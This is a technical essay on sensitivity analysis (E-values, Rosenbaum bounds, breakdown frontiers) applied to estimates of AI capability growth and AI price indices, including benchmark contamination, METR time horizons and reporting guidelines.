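The method comes from the dispute over smoking and lung cancer in the 1950s. The statistician Ronald Fisher argued that some inherited trait might cause both a taste for cigarettes and cancer. In 1959, Jerome Cornfield and five co-authors calculated how common such a trait would have to be. Poole, in *On the Origin of Risk Relativism*, sets out the derivation. Suppose smoking is harmless and a fraction $p_1$ of smokers and $p_0$ of non-smokers have the trait, which raises the risk of cancer from $R_0$ to $R_1$. Smokers' apparent relative risk is then

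$$RR = \frac{p_1 R_1 + (1-p_1)R_0}{p_0 R_1 + (1-p_0)R_0} < \frac{p_1}{p_0}$$

Smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers, so a trait that explained the whole difference would have to be more than nine times as common among smokers. For heavy smokers the factor was about 60. *Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess causality* (Zwahlen, 2009) recounts that Cornfield and his co-authors argued nobody had proposed a trait that came close. One co-author, Abraham Lilienfeld, had data on a possible candidate. People who very often felt like smashing things were 2.6 times as common among smokers as among non-smokers, far too small a difference to explain the link.

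This calculation treated the measured risk as exact. Paul Rosenbaum later developed bounds that include sampling error, much as the value for the interval's edge does. In his method, researchers compare pairs of similar people and assume that hidden differences change the odds of receiving a treatment by at most a factor $\Gamma$. They find the largest $\Gamma$ at which the effect stays statistically significant. *Complex Discontinuity Designs Using Covariates* (2020) applies the method to Chilean pupils who repeated a school year, and finds that the apparent reduction in later repetition is significant up to a $\Gamma$ of 1.34.

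Rosenbaum's bounds limit the largest hidden bias in any matched pair, but the pair with the largest bias may be unrepresentative. *Sensitivity Analysis for Quantiles of Hidden Biases in Matched Observational Studies* (2023) therefore also calculates how large the bias would have to be across many groups to explain away an effect. In its example of smoking and blood cadmium, the bias would have to exceed 82 in at least one matched group and 27 in at least half of them. The calculation above for the four newest models follows the same reasoning.

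A hidden factor must be related to both the treatment and the outcome to produce a false effect. The E-value of VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, combines both requirements in one number. It is the smallest risk ratio that the factor would need with each of them to explain away an observed risk ratio $RR$:

$$E = RR + \sqrt{RR\,(RR-1)}$$

In a Brazilian study, formula-fed infants were 3.9 times as likely to die of respiratory infections as breastfed infants (95% interval 1.8 to 8.7). The E-value is 7.26 for the estimate and 3.0 for the lower end of the interval. To explain the whole effect, maternal smoking, which the study did not measure, would therefore need risk ratios of about 7 with both formula feeding and infant death. *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions* (2015) shows that Cornfield's condition is a special case of the formula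 behind the E-value.

VanderWeele and Ding also show that a statistically stronger result can be easier to explain away. The association between breastfeeding and less childhood leukaemia had a p-value below 0.001 but an E-value of only 1.8, while the association with less ovarian cancer in mothers had a p-value of 0.006 and an E-value of 3.4. Similarly, a growth rate estimated from hundreds of models can have a tiny standard error and still lie close to a threshold.

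### Comparing hidden errors with observed ones

Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, added a formal way to compare a hidden factor with one that researchers have measured. Their robustness value is the share of the remaining variation in both treatment and outcome that a hidden factor would have to explain to reduce an estimate to zero. In their example, a survey from Darfur, people injured in attacks on their villages were more favourable to peace. The robustness value for this estimate is 13.9%, but a hidden factor that explained 7.6% of the remaining variation in both would be enough to make the effect statistically insignificant.

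They then compare the hidden factor with gender, because attackers targeted women for sexual violence and otherwise attacked villages fairly indiscriminately. A hidden factor as strong as gender would explain at most 12% of the remaining variation in attitudes and 1% in injuries. It would reduce the estimated effect to 77% of its original size. A factor three times as strong would reduce it to 32% and could make it statistically insignificant.

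An analyst can express a breakdown value in the same way, as a multiple of measured drift. GSM1k gives a rough drift figure of 0.37, so the breakdown values of 0.89 and 1.29 are 2.4 and 3.5 times the measured drift. These multiples depend on how drift is measured, and Cinelli and Hazlett warn that a weak comparison variable makes a result look more robust than it is. Opoku and Banahene estimate that reworded questions miss about three quarters of the inflation, so measuring drift with them could make the multiples about four times too large.

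A comparison with a measured factor can mislead even when the measurement is good. Cinelli and Hazlett simulated a case with no real effect and a hidden factor exactly as strong as an observed one. The hidden factor distorted the observed factor's raw statistics, so researchers relying on those statistics would have wrongly concluded that an effect remained. According to *How Robust are Robustness Checks?* (2026), there is also no inherent reason why bias from observed variables should indicate the bias from unobserved ones. Likewise, low drift on one benchmark doesn't establish that drift is low on another.

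### A frontier for drift and its change

A single breakdown value shows how far an analyst can relax one assumption before the evidence becomes inconclusive. Masten and Poirier extended the idea to two assumptions at once, which gives a curve called the breakdown frontier. The conclusion holds for every combination of relaxations below the curve, and the evidence is inconclusive above it. The slope shows how much the analyst must strengthen one assumption to relax the other. In their analysis of the wages of former child soldiers in Uganda, weak conclusions held even when both baseline assumptions failed to some degree. Some stronger conclusions held only if chance had largely determined who became a soldier.

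In the constructed example, the two assumptions can be the drift in the earlier period, $d_1$, and the rise in drift between the periods, $\Delta$, so the drift in the later period is $d_1 + \Delta$. With sampling error included, the claim that the doubling time is now under 7 months holds only if $d_1 + \Delta < 0.89$, and the claim of acceleration holds only if $\Delta < 0.45$. The table gives the largest rise in drift at which each claim holds.

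| Drift in the earlier period | Doubling time under 7 months | Growth accelerated | Both claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.4 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| 0.8 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.09 |

On a graph with earlier drift on the horizontal axis, the frontier for both claims is flat at 0.45 until earlier drift reaches about 0.45. It then falls by 0.1 for every additional 0.1 of earlier drift and reaches zero at 0.89. Each limit is too high in 2.5% of samples, so neither is too high in at least 95% of samples.

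The data sometimes rule out small drifts as well. *Salvaging Falsified Instrumental Variable Models* (2018) combines a breakdown frontier with a falsification frontier, the point where assumptions are weak enough to fit the data. Suppose a second benchmark shows growth of 3.6 doublings a year, and drift on both benchmarks lies between 0 and some limit $D$. Ignoring sampling error, the two ranges of possible growth rates overlap only if $D$ is at least 0.6. The lowest growth rate in the overlap is $3.6 - D$, which stays above 1.714 until $D$ reaches 1.89. If both benchmarks measure the same growth rate, the claim about the doubling time therefore holds for limits between 0.6 and 1.89.

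### Objections and replies

Readers can't tell from a breakdown value how likely that much drift is. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025), a review of causal inference, notes that such measures usually require direct judgements about the size of the bias. VanderWeele and Ding see an advantage in leaving that judgement to readers. Critics had complained that researchers could make their results look robust by choosing the assumed strength of a hidden factor, and calculating an E-value doesn't require them to assume a strength.

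An analyst who has a prior can calculate the missing probabilities. With the constructed example's prior (mean 0.4, standard deviation 0.3), drift has a 5% chance of exceeding 0.89 and a 0.2% chance of exceeding 1.29. If drift in the earlier period was zero, its rise has a 44% chance of exceeding 0.45, but with sampling error included, the probability that growth did not accelerate is 7%, and the probability that the true doubling time is over 7 months is 0.7%.

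The result also depends on the threshold, as the next table shows for the measured rate of 3.0.

| Claimed doubling time | Breakdown value, estimate | Breakdown value, interval's edge |
|---|---|---|
| Under 12 months | 2.00 | 1.61 |
| Under 7 months | 1.29 | 0.89 |
| Under 6 months | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| Under 5 months | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Under 4.5 months | 0.33 | None (already uncertain) |

An analyst can make a result look robust by choosing an easy threshold. VanderWeele and Ding's formula works for any threshold, so researchers can report several, and contamination analyses can do the same. A threshold that comes from a decision, such as the date by which a safeguard must be ready, leaves less room for choice.

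Whether a trait could explain an association can also depend on whether we compare ratios or differences. Lilienfeld's trait was 2.6 times as common among smokers, while their risk of dying from coronary disease was only 1.7 times as high in one large American study. Judged by these ratios, the trait could have explained the association. But Poole points out that the trait was only 1.2 percentage points more common among smokers, while their risk of coronary death was 1.3 points higher, so it could not have explained the association. He suspects that people took longer to agree that smoking causes heart disease because they overlooked this.

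A breakdown value can also look large or small depending on the scale used to report it. A drift of 3.2 index points a year would lower Epoch AI's growth rate from 14.2 to 11 index points a year. That drift is equivalent to about 17 percentage points a year on a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope where models score 50%, but about 2 percentage points a year on one with WeirdML's slope where they score 90%.

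Drift could also come from sources other than contamination. If systematic errors in human task times added 0.3 doublings a year, contamination would need to add only 0.59 to reach the breakdown value of 0.89.

Researchers often leave out information needed to interpret a breakdown value. *Use of E-values for addressing confounding in observational studies* (Blum, Tan and Ioannidis, 2020) surveyed 87 papers that reported E-values. Of these, 33 gave one for the estimate but not for the confidence interval, and only 34 named a specific factor that might have biased the result. The survey also found signs that researchers were more likely to report E-values that supported their intended conclusion.

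In their reply, *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values* (2020), VanderWeele and Mathur accept that E-values are sometimes misused and propose three rules. Researchers should report the E-value for the confidence interval as well as for the estimate, discuss specific factors that might be responsible, and compare the E-value with associations measured in the same study or earlier ones. To prevent selective reporting, they want journals to require some sensitivity analysis in every observational study. They also note that 52 of the 69 comparison papers without E-values didn't discuss unmeasured factors.

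None of these defenders proposes a universal cut-off. Cinelli and Hazlett argue that the same robustness value can be reassuring in a study where researchers know how people came to receive the treatment, and worthless in one where they don't. Similarly, a breakdown value of 0.45 doublings a year could be high enough for a trend based on private tasks but far too low for one based on public tests.

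## How much wider the intervals become

The table compares the widths of the growth-rate intervals that a plug-in correction, a Bayesian model and bounds produce in the constructed example. A breakdown value leaves the original interval unchanged. The measured rate is 3.0 doublings a year, with a standard error of 0.20. The plug-in correction subtracts a drift of 0.4. The Bayesian model uses the same drift as its mean, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the bounds assume only that drift lies between 0 and 1.0. Each ratio is the width of an interval divided by the width of the uncorrected interval.

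| Method | Growth, doublings a year (95%) | Width | Ratio | Doubling time, months | Width | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 2.61 to 3.39 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.5 to 4.6 | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Plug-in correction | 2.21 to 2.99 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 4.0 to 5.4 | 1.42 | 1.34 |
| Bayesian model | 1.89 to 3.31 | 1.41 | 1.80 | 3.6 to 6.3 | 2.71 | 2.55 |
| Bounds | 1.67 to 3.33 | 1.66 | 2.11 | 3.6 to 7.2 | 3.58 | 3.36 |

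A plug-in correction with a repaired standard error gives the same interval as the Bayesian model.

The ratios are larger for doubling times because a doubling time is 12 divided by the growth rate. If the interval for growth extends $h$ to either side of $g$, the interval for the doubling time has the width

$$\frac{12}{g-h} - \frac{12}{g+h} = \frac{24\,h}{g^2 - h^2}$$

Lowering $g$ from 3.0 to 2.6 makes the doubling-time interval 1.34 times as wide, even if $h$ stays the same. A plug-in correction therefore widens the interval by a third without allowing for any uncertainty about drift. In the Bayesian model, $h$ is also 1.80 times as large, which accounts for most of the remaining increase.

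The bounds are wider than the Bayesian interval partly because a Bayesian model with normal errors adds the variances of drift and sampling error, while the bounds add the full range of drift to the allowance for sampling error. Even with a prior that makes every drift between 0 and 1.0 equally likely, the credible interval is 1.31 wide, about a fifth narrower than the bounds.

### The width rule

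When sampling error and the uncertainty about drift are independent and normally distributed, their variances add. Allowing for drift therefore widens the growth interval by a factor of

$$\sqrt{1 + \left(\frac{\sigma_d}{\text{SE}}\right)^2}$$

where $\sigma_d$ is the standard deviation of drift and SE is the standard error of the measured growth rate. In the example, this is $\sqrt{1 + (0.3/0.20)^2}$, or 1.80. The factor is the same for 90% and 95% intervals. It doesn't depend on the central estimate of drift, which moves the interval without widening it.

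The next table varies the number of models in the example, and so the standard error, and keeps everything else fixed.

| Number of models | Standard error | Uncorrected width | Bayesian width (ratio) | Width of bounds (ratio) | Share of Bayesian variance due to drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter as many | 0.40 | 1.57 | 1.96 (1.25) | 2.32 (1.48) | 36% |
| As in the example | 0.20 | 0.78 | 1.41 (1.80) | 1.66 (2.11) | 69% |
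| 4 times as many | 0.10 | 0.39 | 1.24 (3.16) | 1.33 (3.39) | 90% |
| 16 times as many | 0.05 | 0.20 | 1.19 (6.08) | 1.16 (5.94) | 97% |

Using 16 times as many models narrows the uncorrected interval by 75%, but the Bayesian interval by only 16%. Halving the uncertainty about drift to 0.15 would narrow the Bayesian interval by 31% without adding any models to the trend. That would take about four times as many tasks in each of the matched tests that measure drift, or roughly 560 instead of 140.

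In the last row, the bounds are slightly narrower than the Bayesian interval. Sampling error is so small there that almost all the width comes from the assumed range of drift, which is 1.0 doublings a year wide for the bounds and 1.18 for the central 95% of the normal prior.

The rule can also be used to estimate how much published intervals would widen. METR's interval for models since 2023 (107 to 161 days) implies a standard error of about 0.29 doublings a year, so a drift uncertainty of 0.3 doublings a year would widen the interval by a factor of 1.4. The original interval for 2019 to 2025 implies a standard error of about 0.17, so the same drift uncertainty would double its width. But 0.3 is less plausible over six years, because it would add up to 1.8 doublings of inflation. A drift uncertainty of 0.1 would widen the original interval by only 16%.

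Epoch AI's index rises at a measured rate of 14.2 points a year, with a 90% interval of roughly 13 to 15.3. The drift estimated from GSM1k has a standard error of 1.8 points. Adding that uncertainty while keeping the central estimate at 14.2 would widen the interval to about 11 to 17 points a year, nearly three times its original width. That is probably too wide for an index of many benchmarks, since the 1.8 comes from seven models on a single test.

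If the analyst estimates growth and drift partly from the same scores, their errors are correlated. With a correlation of $\rho$, the factor becomes

$$\sqrt{1 + r^2 - 2\rho r}, \qquad r = \sigma_d/\text{SE}$$

In the earlier example of subtracting the gaps between an old and a new test, $\rho$ was about 0.67, so the interval became only 1.1 times as wide instead of 1.8 times.

### Suspect benchmarks in an index of AI prices

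Zhu's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) gives a real example of how much a result can depend on a few suspect benchmarks. The study measures how fast the quality-adjusted price of AI services fell between January 2025 and July 2026, not how fast capability grew.

The adjustment matters because providers seldom change the price of a model already on sale. Improvements arrive in new models, which cost about as much as the models they surpass. An index that follows each model's own price misses this and fell by only 0.07 a year in natural logarithms, or 7%. Zhu instead regresses the posted price $p_{et}$ of each listing $e$ in month $t$ on the model's capability $\theta_e$, with a separate term $\delta_t$ for each month:

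$$\log p_{et} = \alpha + \beta\,\theta_e + \delta_t + \varepsilon_{et}$$

The monthly terms show how the price of a fixed level of capability changes over time. The coefficient $\beta$, the price gradient, is the difference in log price associated with a one-standard-deviation difference in capability. Zhu re-estimates the regression in rolling 13-month windows so that the gradient can change too.

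The capability numbers come from 4,605 scores of 782 models on 64 benchmarks. The equation is a straight line on the log-odds scale, much like the one behind Epoch AI's index, and gives each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. Ten benchmarks serve as anchors that connect older models to newer ones. An anchor must have at least ten scores from models released before July 2024 and ten from later models, and it must still distinguish the later models from one another. Zhu fits the anchors first, then holds their difficulties and slopes fixed while fitting everything else, so a defect in an anchor affects the whole scale.

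Zhu then checked whether each anchor behaved the same way for models released in different years, after allowing for scores near the ceiling. Six of the nine anchors Zhu could check did not. Contamination would produce this pattern, but models from different years also differ in other ways. A more direct test, comparing models released before and after a benchmark's publication, was impossible for seven of the ten anchors because those anchors are older than nearly all the models. Developers had also reported 40% of the anchor scores themselves, compared with 19% of the scores on other benchmarks.

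The capability estimates are uncertain too, and some far more than others. Their standard errors range from 0.03 to 3.3, with a median of 0.135. Zhu compared three ways of dealing with this error:

- *Point estimates* treat each capability number as exact.
- *Plausible values* are random draws from the range of capabilities compatible with a model's scores. Zhu makes 20 draws for each model, calculates the index for each draw and combines the results with Rubin's rules. Zhu had chosen this method in advance.
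- *Regression calibration* pulls each estimate towards the average for models that went on sale in the same month, and pulls uncertain estimates harder.

Regression calibration multiplies each model's distance from that average by $\tau^2/(\tau^2 + s_m^2)$, where $s_m$ is the model's standard error and $\tau^2$ is the variance of true capability around the average. Zhu estimates $\tau^2$ at 0.275, so the distance shrinks to 94% of its original size for a model with the median standard error and to 22% for one with a standard error of 1.0.

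The table gives the annual fall in log price for each method, with and without the six flagged anchors. A negative number means prices rose.

| Treatment of error | All ten anchors | Without the six flagged | Reduction in the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible values | 0.51 (0.11 to 0.89) | 0.34 (−0.17 to 0.79) | 0.17 (−0.32 to 0.67) |
| Regression calibration | 0.75 (0.43 to 1.07) | 0.35 (−0.001 to 0.71) | 0.40 (0.23 to 0.59) |
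| Point estimates | 0.89 (0.59 to 1.19) | 0.38 (0.04 to 0.72) | 0.51 (0.30 to 0.74) |

Dropping the flagged anchors widened the 95% intervals by only 11 to 23% but cut two of the three rates by more than half. An interval from any one cell therefore leaves out most of the uncertainty about which cell is right, and Zhu doesn't know which treatment of error is correct. A range covering all six intervals would run from −0.17 to 1.19, making it 1.7 times as wide as the interval Zhu had planned to report and 2.3 times as wide as the one for point estimates with all ten anchors. These ratios happen to be close to those in the constructed example.

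As with doubling times, the uncertainty looks larger when we express the rates as halving times. The central estimates range from 0.34 to 0.89 a year, which means quality-adjusted prices halve in 9 to 24 months. At the lower end of the planned interval, a fall of 0.11 a year, they would take more than six years to halve.

With regression calibration, the interval runs from 0.43 to 1.07 with the flagged anchors and from −0.001 to 0.71 without them. These intervals overlap, but the reduction in the rate is still clearly above zero because both rates come from the same prices, so much of their sampling error cancels in the difference. Analysts who compare a trend before and after dropping suspect benchmarks should therefore calculate an interval for the change itself rather than check whether the two intervals overlap.

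Some choices unrelated to capability also changed the rate. Starting one month later lowered the planned estimate from 0.51 to 0.43, because much of the decline came in a few months when new models went on sale. Including August 2026 raised it to 0.73, which was the main result in the first version of the study. Zhu later excluded that month because its prices came from a different source. Among the 203 models with prices in both July and August, the median price change was zero.

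### Why the ranking stayed the same but the rate fell

The order of the models hardly changed when Zhu dropped the six anchors, with a rank correlation of 0.998 between the two sets of capability estimates (1 would mean an identical order). But the price regression also uses how far apart the models' capabilities are, which a rank correlation doesn't measure. For example, capabilities of 1, 2 and 3 give the same ranking as capabilities of 1, 2 and 5, although the gap between the last two is three times as large in the second set.

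For any two consecutive months in a window, the regression splits the change in the index exactly into a price part and a quality part:

$$\delta_t - \delta_{t-1} = \big(\overline{\log p}_t - \overline{\log p}_{t-1}\big) - \beta\,\big(\bar\theta_t - \bar\theta_{t-1}\big)$$

Bars denote averages over the models on sale. Average posted prices rose by 0.07 a year whichever anchors Zhu used, so the whole decline comes from the quality part, which is the gain in average capability multiplied by the price gradient. With point estimates, dropping the flagged anchors cut the median gradient from 1.00 to 0.48 but barely changed the capability gain over the period, which went from 1.48 to 1.55 standard deviations.

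The price result is no evidence that contamination had exaggerated capability growth, because the gain stayed between 1.45 and 1.57 standard deviations across all six combinations of treatment and anchors. But the result doesn't rule out exaggeration either. The gain is an average over all models on sale, while capability trends usually follow the leading ones. Zhu also measures the gain in standard deviations of capability, which would hide a uniform compression of the scale, as would Epoch AI's method of fixing the gap between two models at 20 points.

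### Why draws made without prices understate the gradient

The plausible values give a lower rate than the point estimates because Zhu drew them from the benchmark scores alone, without using prices. Suppose $m$ is the best estimate of a model's capability from its scores and $v$ is the variance of the remaining uncertainty. True capability is $\theta = m + e$, where $e$ has variance $v$. A plausible value is $\theta^* = m + e^*$, where $e^*$ has the same variance but is random noise. Buyers and sellers respond to the real $e$, for example by accepting a higher price for a model that is better than its scores suggest, but $e^*$ has no connection with prices. The estimated gradient is then

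$$\beta^* = \frac{\text{Cov}(\log p,\, \theta^*)}{\text{Var}(\theta^*)} = \beta\;\frac{\text{Var}(m)}{\text{Var}(m) + v}$$

If 60% of the variance in the draws comes from differences between the best estimates and 40% from uncertainty, the gradient estimated from them is 60% of its true size. In Zhu's data, the gradient from plausible values was typically 0.61 times the gradient from point estimates. A smaller gradient adjusts less for improvements in models, which makes the quality-adjusted decline look slower.

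Drawing the values from scores and prices together would remove this bias. Regression calibration also avoids it, provided that its assumptions about the errors are right, because it uses estimates like $m$ without added noise. The bias also explains why the effect of the flagged anchors seems small with plausible values. The method shrank the gradient more when all anchors were in use, so removing the flagged ones lowered it less.

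When estimating capability growth, capability is the dependent variable and release dates are known exactly, so random noise in capability scatters the points without flattening the trend line. Growth can still be underestimated if the analyst estimates capability without using release dates and pulls every estimate towards a common average. If each estimate keeps only 90% of the model's true distance from that average, true growth of 14 index points a year appears as 12.6. Epoch AI's wide, flat priors largely avoid this bias, as does a Bayesian model that includes the trend line.

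### METR's checks of its success curves

Errors unrelated to contamination can also change estimates of capability more than estimates of growth. In March 2026, METR tested how much its time horizons depend on the shape of the curve that links a model's success rate to task length. The usual logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail even those. A few such failures flatten the fitted curve, which lengthens the 50% horizon and shortens the 80% horizon.

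The two horizons are connected by

$$h_{80} = h_{50}\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta_m}$$

where $\beta_m$ is the steepness of the curve. To see the effect, METR changed every failure of Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks under 15 minutes into a success. This made the model's record strictly better, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to just over 2 hours. In the formula, $\beta_m$ rose from about 0.6 to nearly 1.

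METR then tried 11 other ways of fitting the curve. Some gave every model's curve the same steepness or allowed for occasional failures on easy tasks, and others assumed no particular shape. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. The results generally stayed within METR's intervals, but this is a weak test for Opus 4.6 because its interval is so wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra attributes the width to the model being near the limit of METR's tasks, which include few tasks long enough to distinguish stronger models.

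METR's note doesn't report doubling times for the alternative curves, but Gulyas (2026), in *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons*, calculated them for 18 models released from March 2023 to December 2025. Gulyas replaced the logistic curve with one that can take any shape as long as the success rate never rises with task length, and it predicted held-out results somewhat better. The doubling time of the 50% horizon lengthened from 121 to 130 days, which lowers growth by 7%, from 3.0 to 2.8 doublings a year. The doubling time of the 80% horizon shortened from 121 to 111 days. The choice of curve changed growth by less than a tenth, but it changed some horizons by a third or more.

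How much the growth estimate changes depends on which models the new curve affects. When Nguyen and Fithian allowed difficulty to rise unevenly with task length, some horizons between 2 and 15 minutes moved outside METR's 95% intervals. In a trend that starts in 2019, models with horizons in this range are near the middle and have little effect on the slope. But in the series that Gulyas used, they are the six oldest models. Lengthening all six horizons by a fifth would lower the growth rate by about 0.13 doublings a year.

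### Errors in the human task times

In March, METR was most uncertain about how long the tasks take humans. It compared repeated attempts at the same task and found that 80% of individual times were within a factor of about 3 of the true value. Experts estimated the times for tasks without a valid timing, and 80% of their estimates were within a factor of 4.

Errors in recorded task times can lengthen the estimated horizons of the strongest models even if the times are too high as often as they are too low. The longest recorded times are more likely than others to be overestimates, so a model that succeeds at those tasks gets too much credit. As a check, METR reduced every task time above 8 hours to 8 hours. The 50% horizons of recent models fell by 10 to 15%, and those of older models changed less.

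METR also used simulation-extrapolation, a method that estimates the effect of noise by adding more of it. It works in three steps:

1. The analyst adds random errors to the task times at several levels, where level $\lambda = 1$ adds about as much noise as the data already contain. METR created 200 data sets at each level.
2. The analyst recalculates the horizons and fits a curve to their average change, here $h(\lambda) = h(0)\,e^{b\lambda}$.
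3. The analyst extends the curve back to $\lambda = -1$, which represents data without noise.

For Opus 4.6, this lowered the 50% horizon by 36%. The last step is the weak point because it extends the curve to noise levels with no data. Across the simulations, doubling the noise increased the horizon by anywhere from 0% to 150%, and METR could not rule out that the correct reduction is zero or as much as 60%.

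The correction made little difference to the 50% horizons of models released before Claude Opus 4.5, so it lowers only the newest end of the trend and reduces growth. We can estimate the size of this effect with the bias formula. In Gulyas's series, the two newest models are Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and their weights in the slope add up to 0.18. Reducing both horizons by 36%, or 0.65 doublings, would lower growth by about 0.11 doublings a year and lengthen the doubling time from 121 to 126 days. A 60% reduction would lengthen it to about 131 days.

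In November 2026, ErnestScribbler carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the trend, which widened the intervals for the horizons by 14%. By the width rule, the added uncertainty was a little over half as large as the sampling error ($\sqrt{1.14^2 - 1} = 0.55$). A source of error can therefore be substantial and still widen an interval only slightly.

Other changes moved the horizons much more. METR averages only successful human attempts, and taking failed attempts into account lengthened the horizons by 28 to 47%. But this change and the systematic error that moves horizons by a factor of 2.3 each changed the doubling time by less than 10%. Although the typical change may be much smaller, at 3.0 doublings a year a 10% change would be about 0.3 doublings a year, as large as the example's uncertainty about drift.

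### Why the horizons moved and growth did not

Suppose METR's human times are all too short by the same factor, so that the true time for each task is $c$ times the recorded time. The logistic curve depends only on the ratio of a model's horizon to the task time, so correcting the times multiplies every horizon by $c$ as well. On the log scale, every model moves by $\log_2 c$ doublings. In the bias formula, this uniform shift cancels, just as constant inflation does:

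$$\sum_m w_m \log_2 c = \log_2 c \sum_m w_m = 0$$

A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which is a large error in any one horizon but doesn't change the slope. The adjustment for failed attempts was not quite uniform, but even if it had risen steadily from 28% for the oldest model's horizon to 47% for the newest's, it would have added only about 0.07 doublings a year to the slope over a series as long as Gulyas's.

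Growth does change if the error depends on the length of the task. Suppose the true time is $c\,t^{k}$, where $t$ is the recorded time. Each corrected horizon is then $c\,h^{k}$, and its logarithm is

$$\log_2 (c\,h^k) = \log_2 c + k\log_2 h$$

The first term still cancels, but the growth rate is multiplied by $k$.

This could happen if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals. They would finish faster than typical professionals, so the recorded times for long tasks would be too short, and so would the horizons of the newest models. For example, suppose the recorded time is right for 1-minute tasks but is only half the typical professional's time for tasks recorded as 16 hours, with the error growing steadily in between. These two lengths are 9.9 doublings apart on the recorded scale and 10.9 on the corrected one, so $k$ is 1.10. Measured growth of 3.0 doublings a year would then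 mean true growth of 3.3, and the doubling time would be 3.6 months instead of 4.0.

If the professionals on the hardest tasks were faster than typical ones, progress would look slower than it is, which could partly offset the effect of rising contamination. If they were five times as fast, growth would be 23% higher, a larger change than any variation in the November analysis produced. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to test for this bias.

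## Reporting a growth rate with contamination uncertainty

Readers of a published growth rate should be able to judge it and to redo it with their own view of drift. They need five things for that:

1. The quantity claimed, which means the models, tasks, success rate and period, and whether the rate is as measured or corrected for drift.
2. The interval from sampling error alone, with its level (90% or 95%).
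3. The interval with contamination included, and the method behind it.
4. The assumed range of drift and where it comes from.
5. The breakdown value for the headline conclusion, which is the smallest drift that would overturn it.

If the analyst in the constructed example published only the corrected interval of 1.89 to 3.31 doublings a year, readers couldn't tell how much of its width came from the analyst's judgement about drift. If the analyst also published the measured rate of 3.0 and its standard error of 0.20, readers could replace that judgement with their own. For example, a reader who estimates drift at 0.2 doublings a year, with a standard deviation of 0.2, would subtract it from the measured rate and add the variances of the two estimates to get 2.8 doublings a year, with a 95% interval of 2.25 to 3.35.

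A growth-rate report starts with the quantity measured because people often mistake a benchmark trend for a broader claim. METR explained in a January 2026 note that a time horizon measures how much human labour an AI model can replace with a 50% success rate, not how long the model can work unattended. The horizon also depends heavily on the kind of work. METR found fairly similar horizons for mathematics and software, but 40 to 100 times shorter ones for tasks that require a model to operate a computer by sight.

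*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If these ratios stayed constant over time, the growth rate would be the same, but Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend imply. A growth rate measured on benchmark tasks therefore needs to be labeled as a benchmark growth rate, even if contamination is zero.

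A horizon also reduces a success curve to one number. Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing diagnostic charts alongside that number, including one showing each model's chance of success at several task lengths.

### Matching the method to the evidence

| What the analyst has | Method | What to publish with the result |
|---|---|---|
| A matched clean test that the same models have taken | Fit the trend to the clean test | Its standard error and the checks on its difficulty |
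| An estimate of drift from other models or another benchmark | Subtract it and add the variances | Both standard errors |
| An index that mixes clean and exposed benchmarks | Bayesian model | The list of clean benchmarks, and the prior and posterior for drift |
| Limits on drift, but no view of what is likely within them | Bounds | The limits, so that readers can substitute their own |
| One yes-or-no claim | Breakdown value | The threshold and the reason for choosing it |

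A clean test should get this priority only if it is large enough. In the constructed example, the corrected rate has a standard error of 0.36 doublings a year. A clean test that estimates the growth rate to within 0.22 is clearly better, but one as small as METR's set of fully private tasks, with an error of 1.38, is clearly worse. An analyst with a small clean test should use it as one input to a Bayesian model.

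When the evidence on drift is weak, the choice between a prior and bounds depends on how readers will use the result. Someone who has to weigh the harm of acting too early against the harm of acting too late needs probabilities, which bounds don't provide. In that case, the analyst should publish the result under at least two priors. Bounds are easier to defend when readers disagree about contamination and no single decision is at stake, because people with quite different opinions can accept the same bounds.

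When an estimate is close to a threshold, the estimate and its interval are more informative than a yes-or-no claim. In August 2026 Anthropic wrote in a public report that AI had sped up its research considerably, but less than twofold. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) says that the private version of the report put the central estimate just below two and called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The breakdown value of the public claim on that indicator was 0.03. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models of the time had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

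### Traps of doubling times

A doubling time should be reported with both ends of its interval, not as one number plus or minus another. In the example, the corrected doubling time is 4.6 months, and its interval extends 1.7 months above that and 1.0 month below. Writing "4.6 ± 1.4 months" gives about the right width but makes both ends too low. Reporting the growth rate as well gives readers a number they can use in calculations.

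Some writers prefer to report a growth factor per year. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's January update, puts recent growth at about 10 times a year (3.3 doublings), compared with about 3 times a year (1.6 doublings) before 2024. A growth factor has the opposite skew from a doubling time because it grows exponentially with the rate. In the example, 2.6 doublings a year is a factor of 6.1, with an interval from 3.7 to 9.9, which extends further towards fast growth than towards slow growth. The same evidence can look alarming or reassuring depending on whether a headline gives the growth factor or the doubling time.

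If growth may be near zero, the doubling time has no upper limit, and converting the ends of the growth interval to doubling times gives a meaningless result. For example, if growth is between −0.5 and 4 doublings a year, dividing 12 months by each end gives −24 and 3 months. Sorting those numbers produces an interval from −24 to 3 months, which excludes every doubling time consistent with the data except 3 months. The correct statement is that the horizon doubles every 3 months or more slowly, or is not growing at all.

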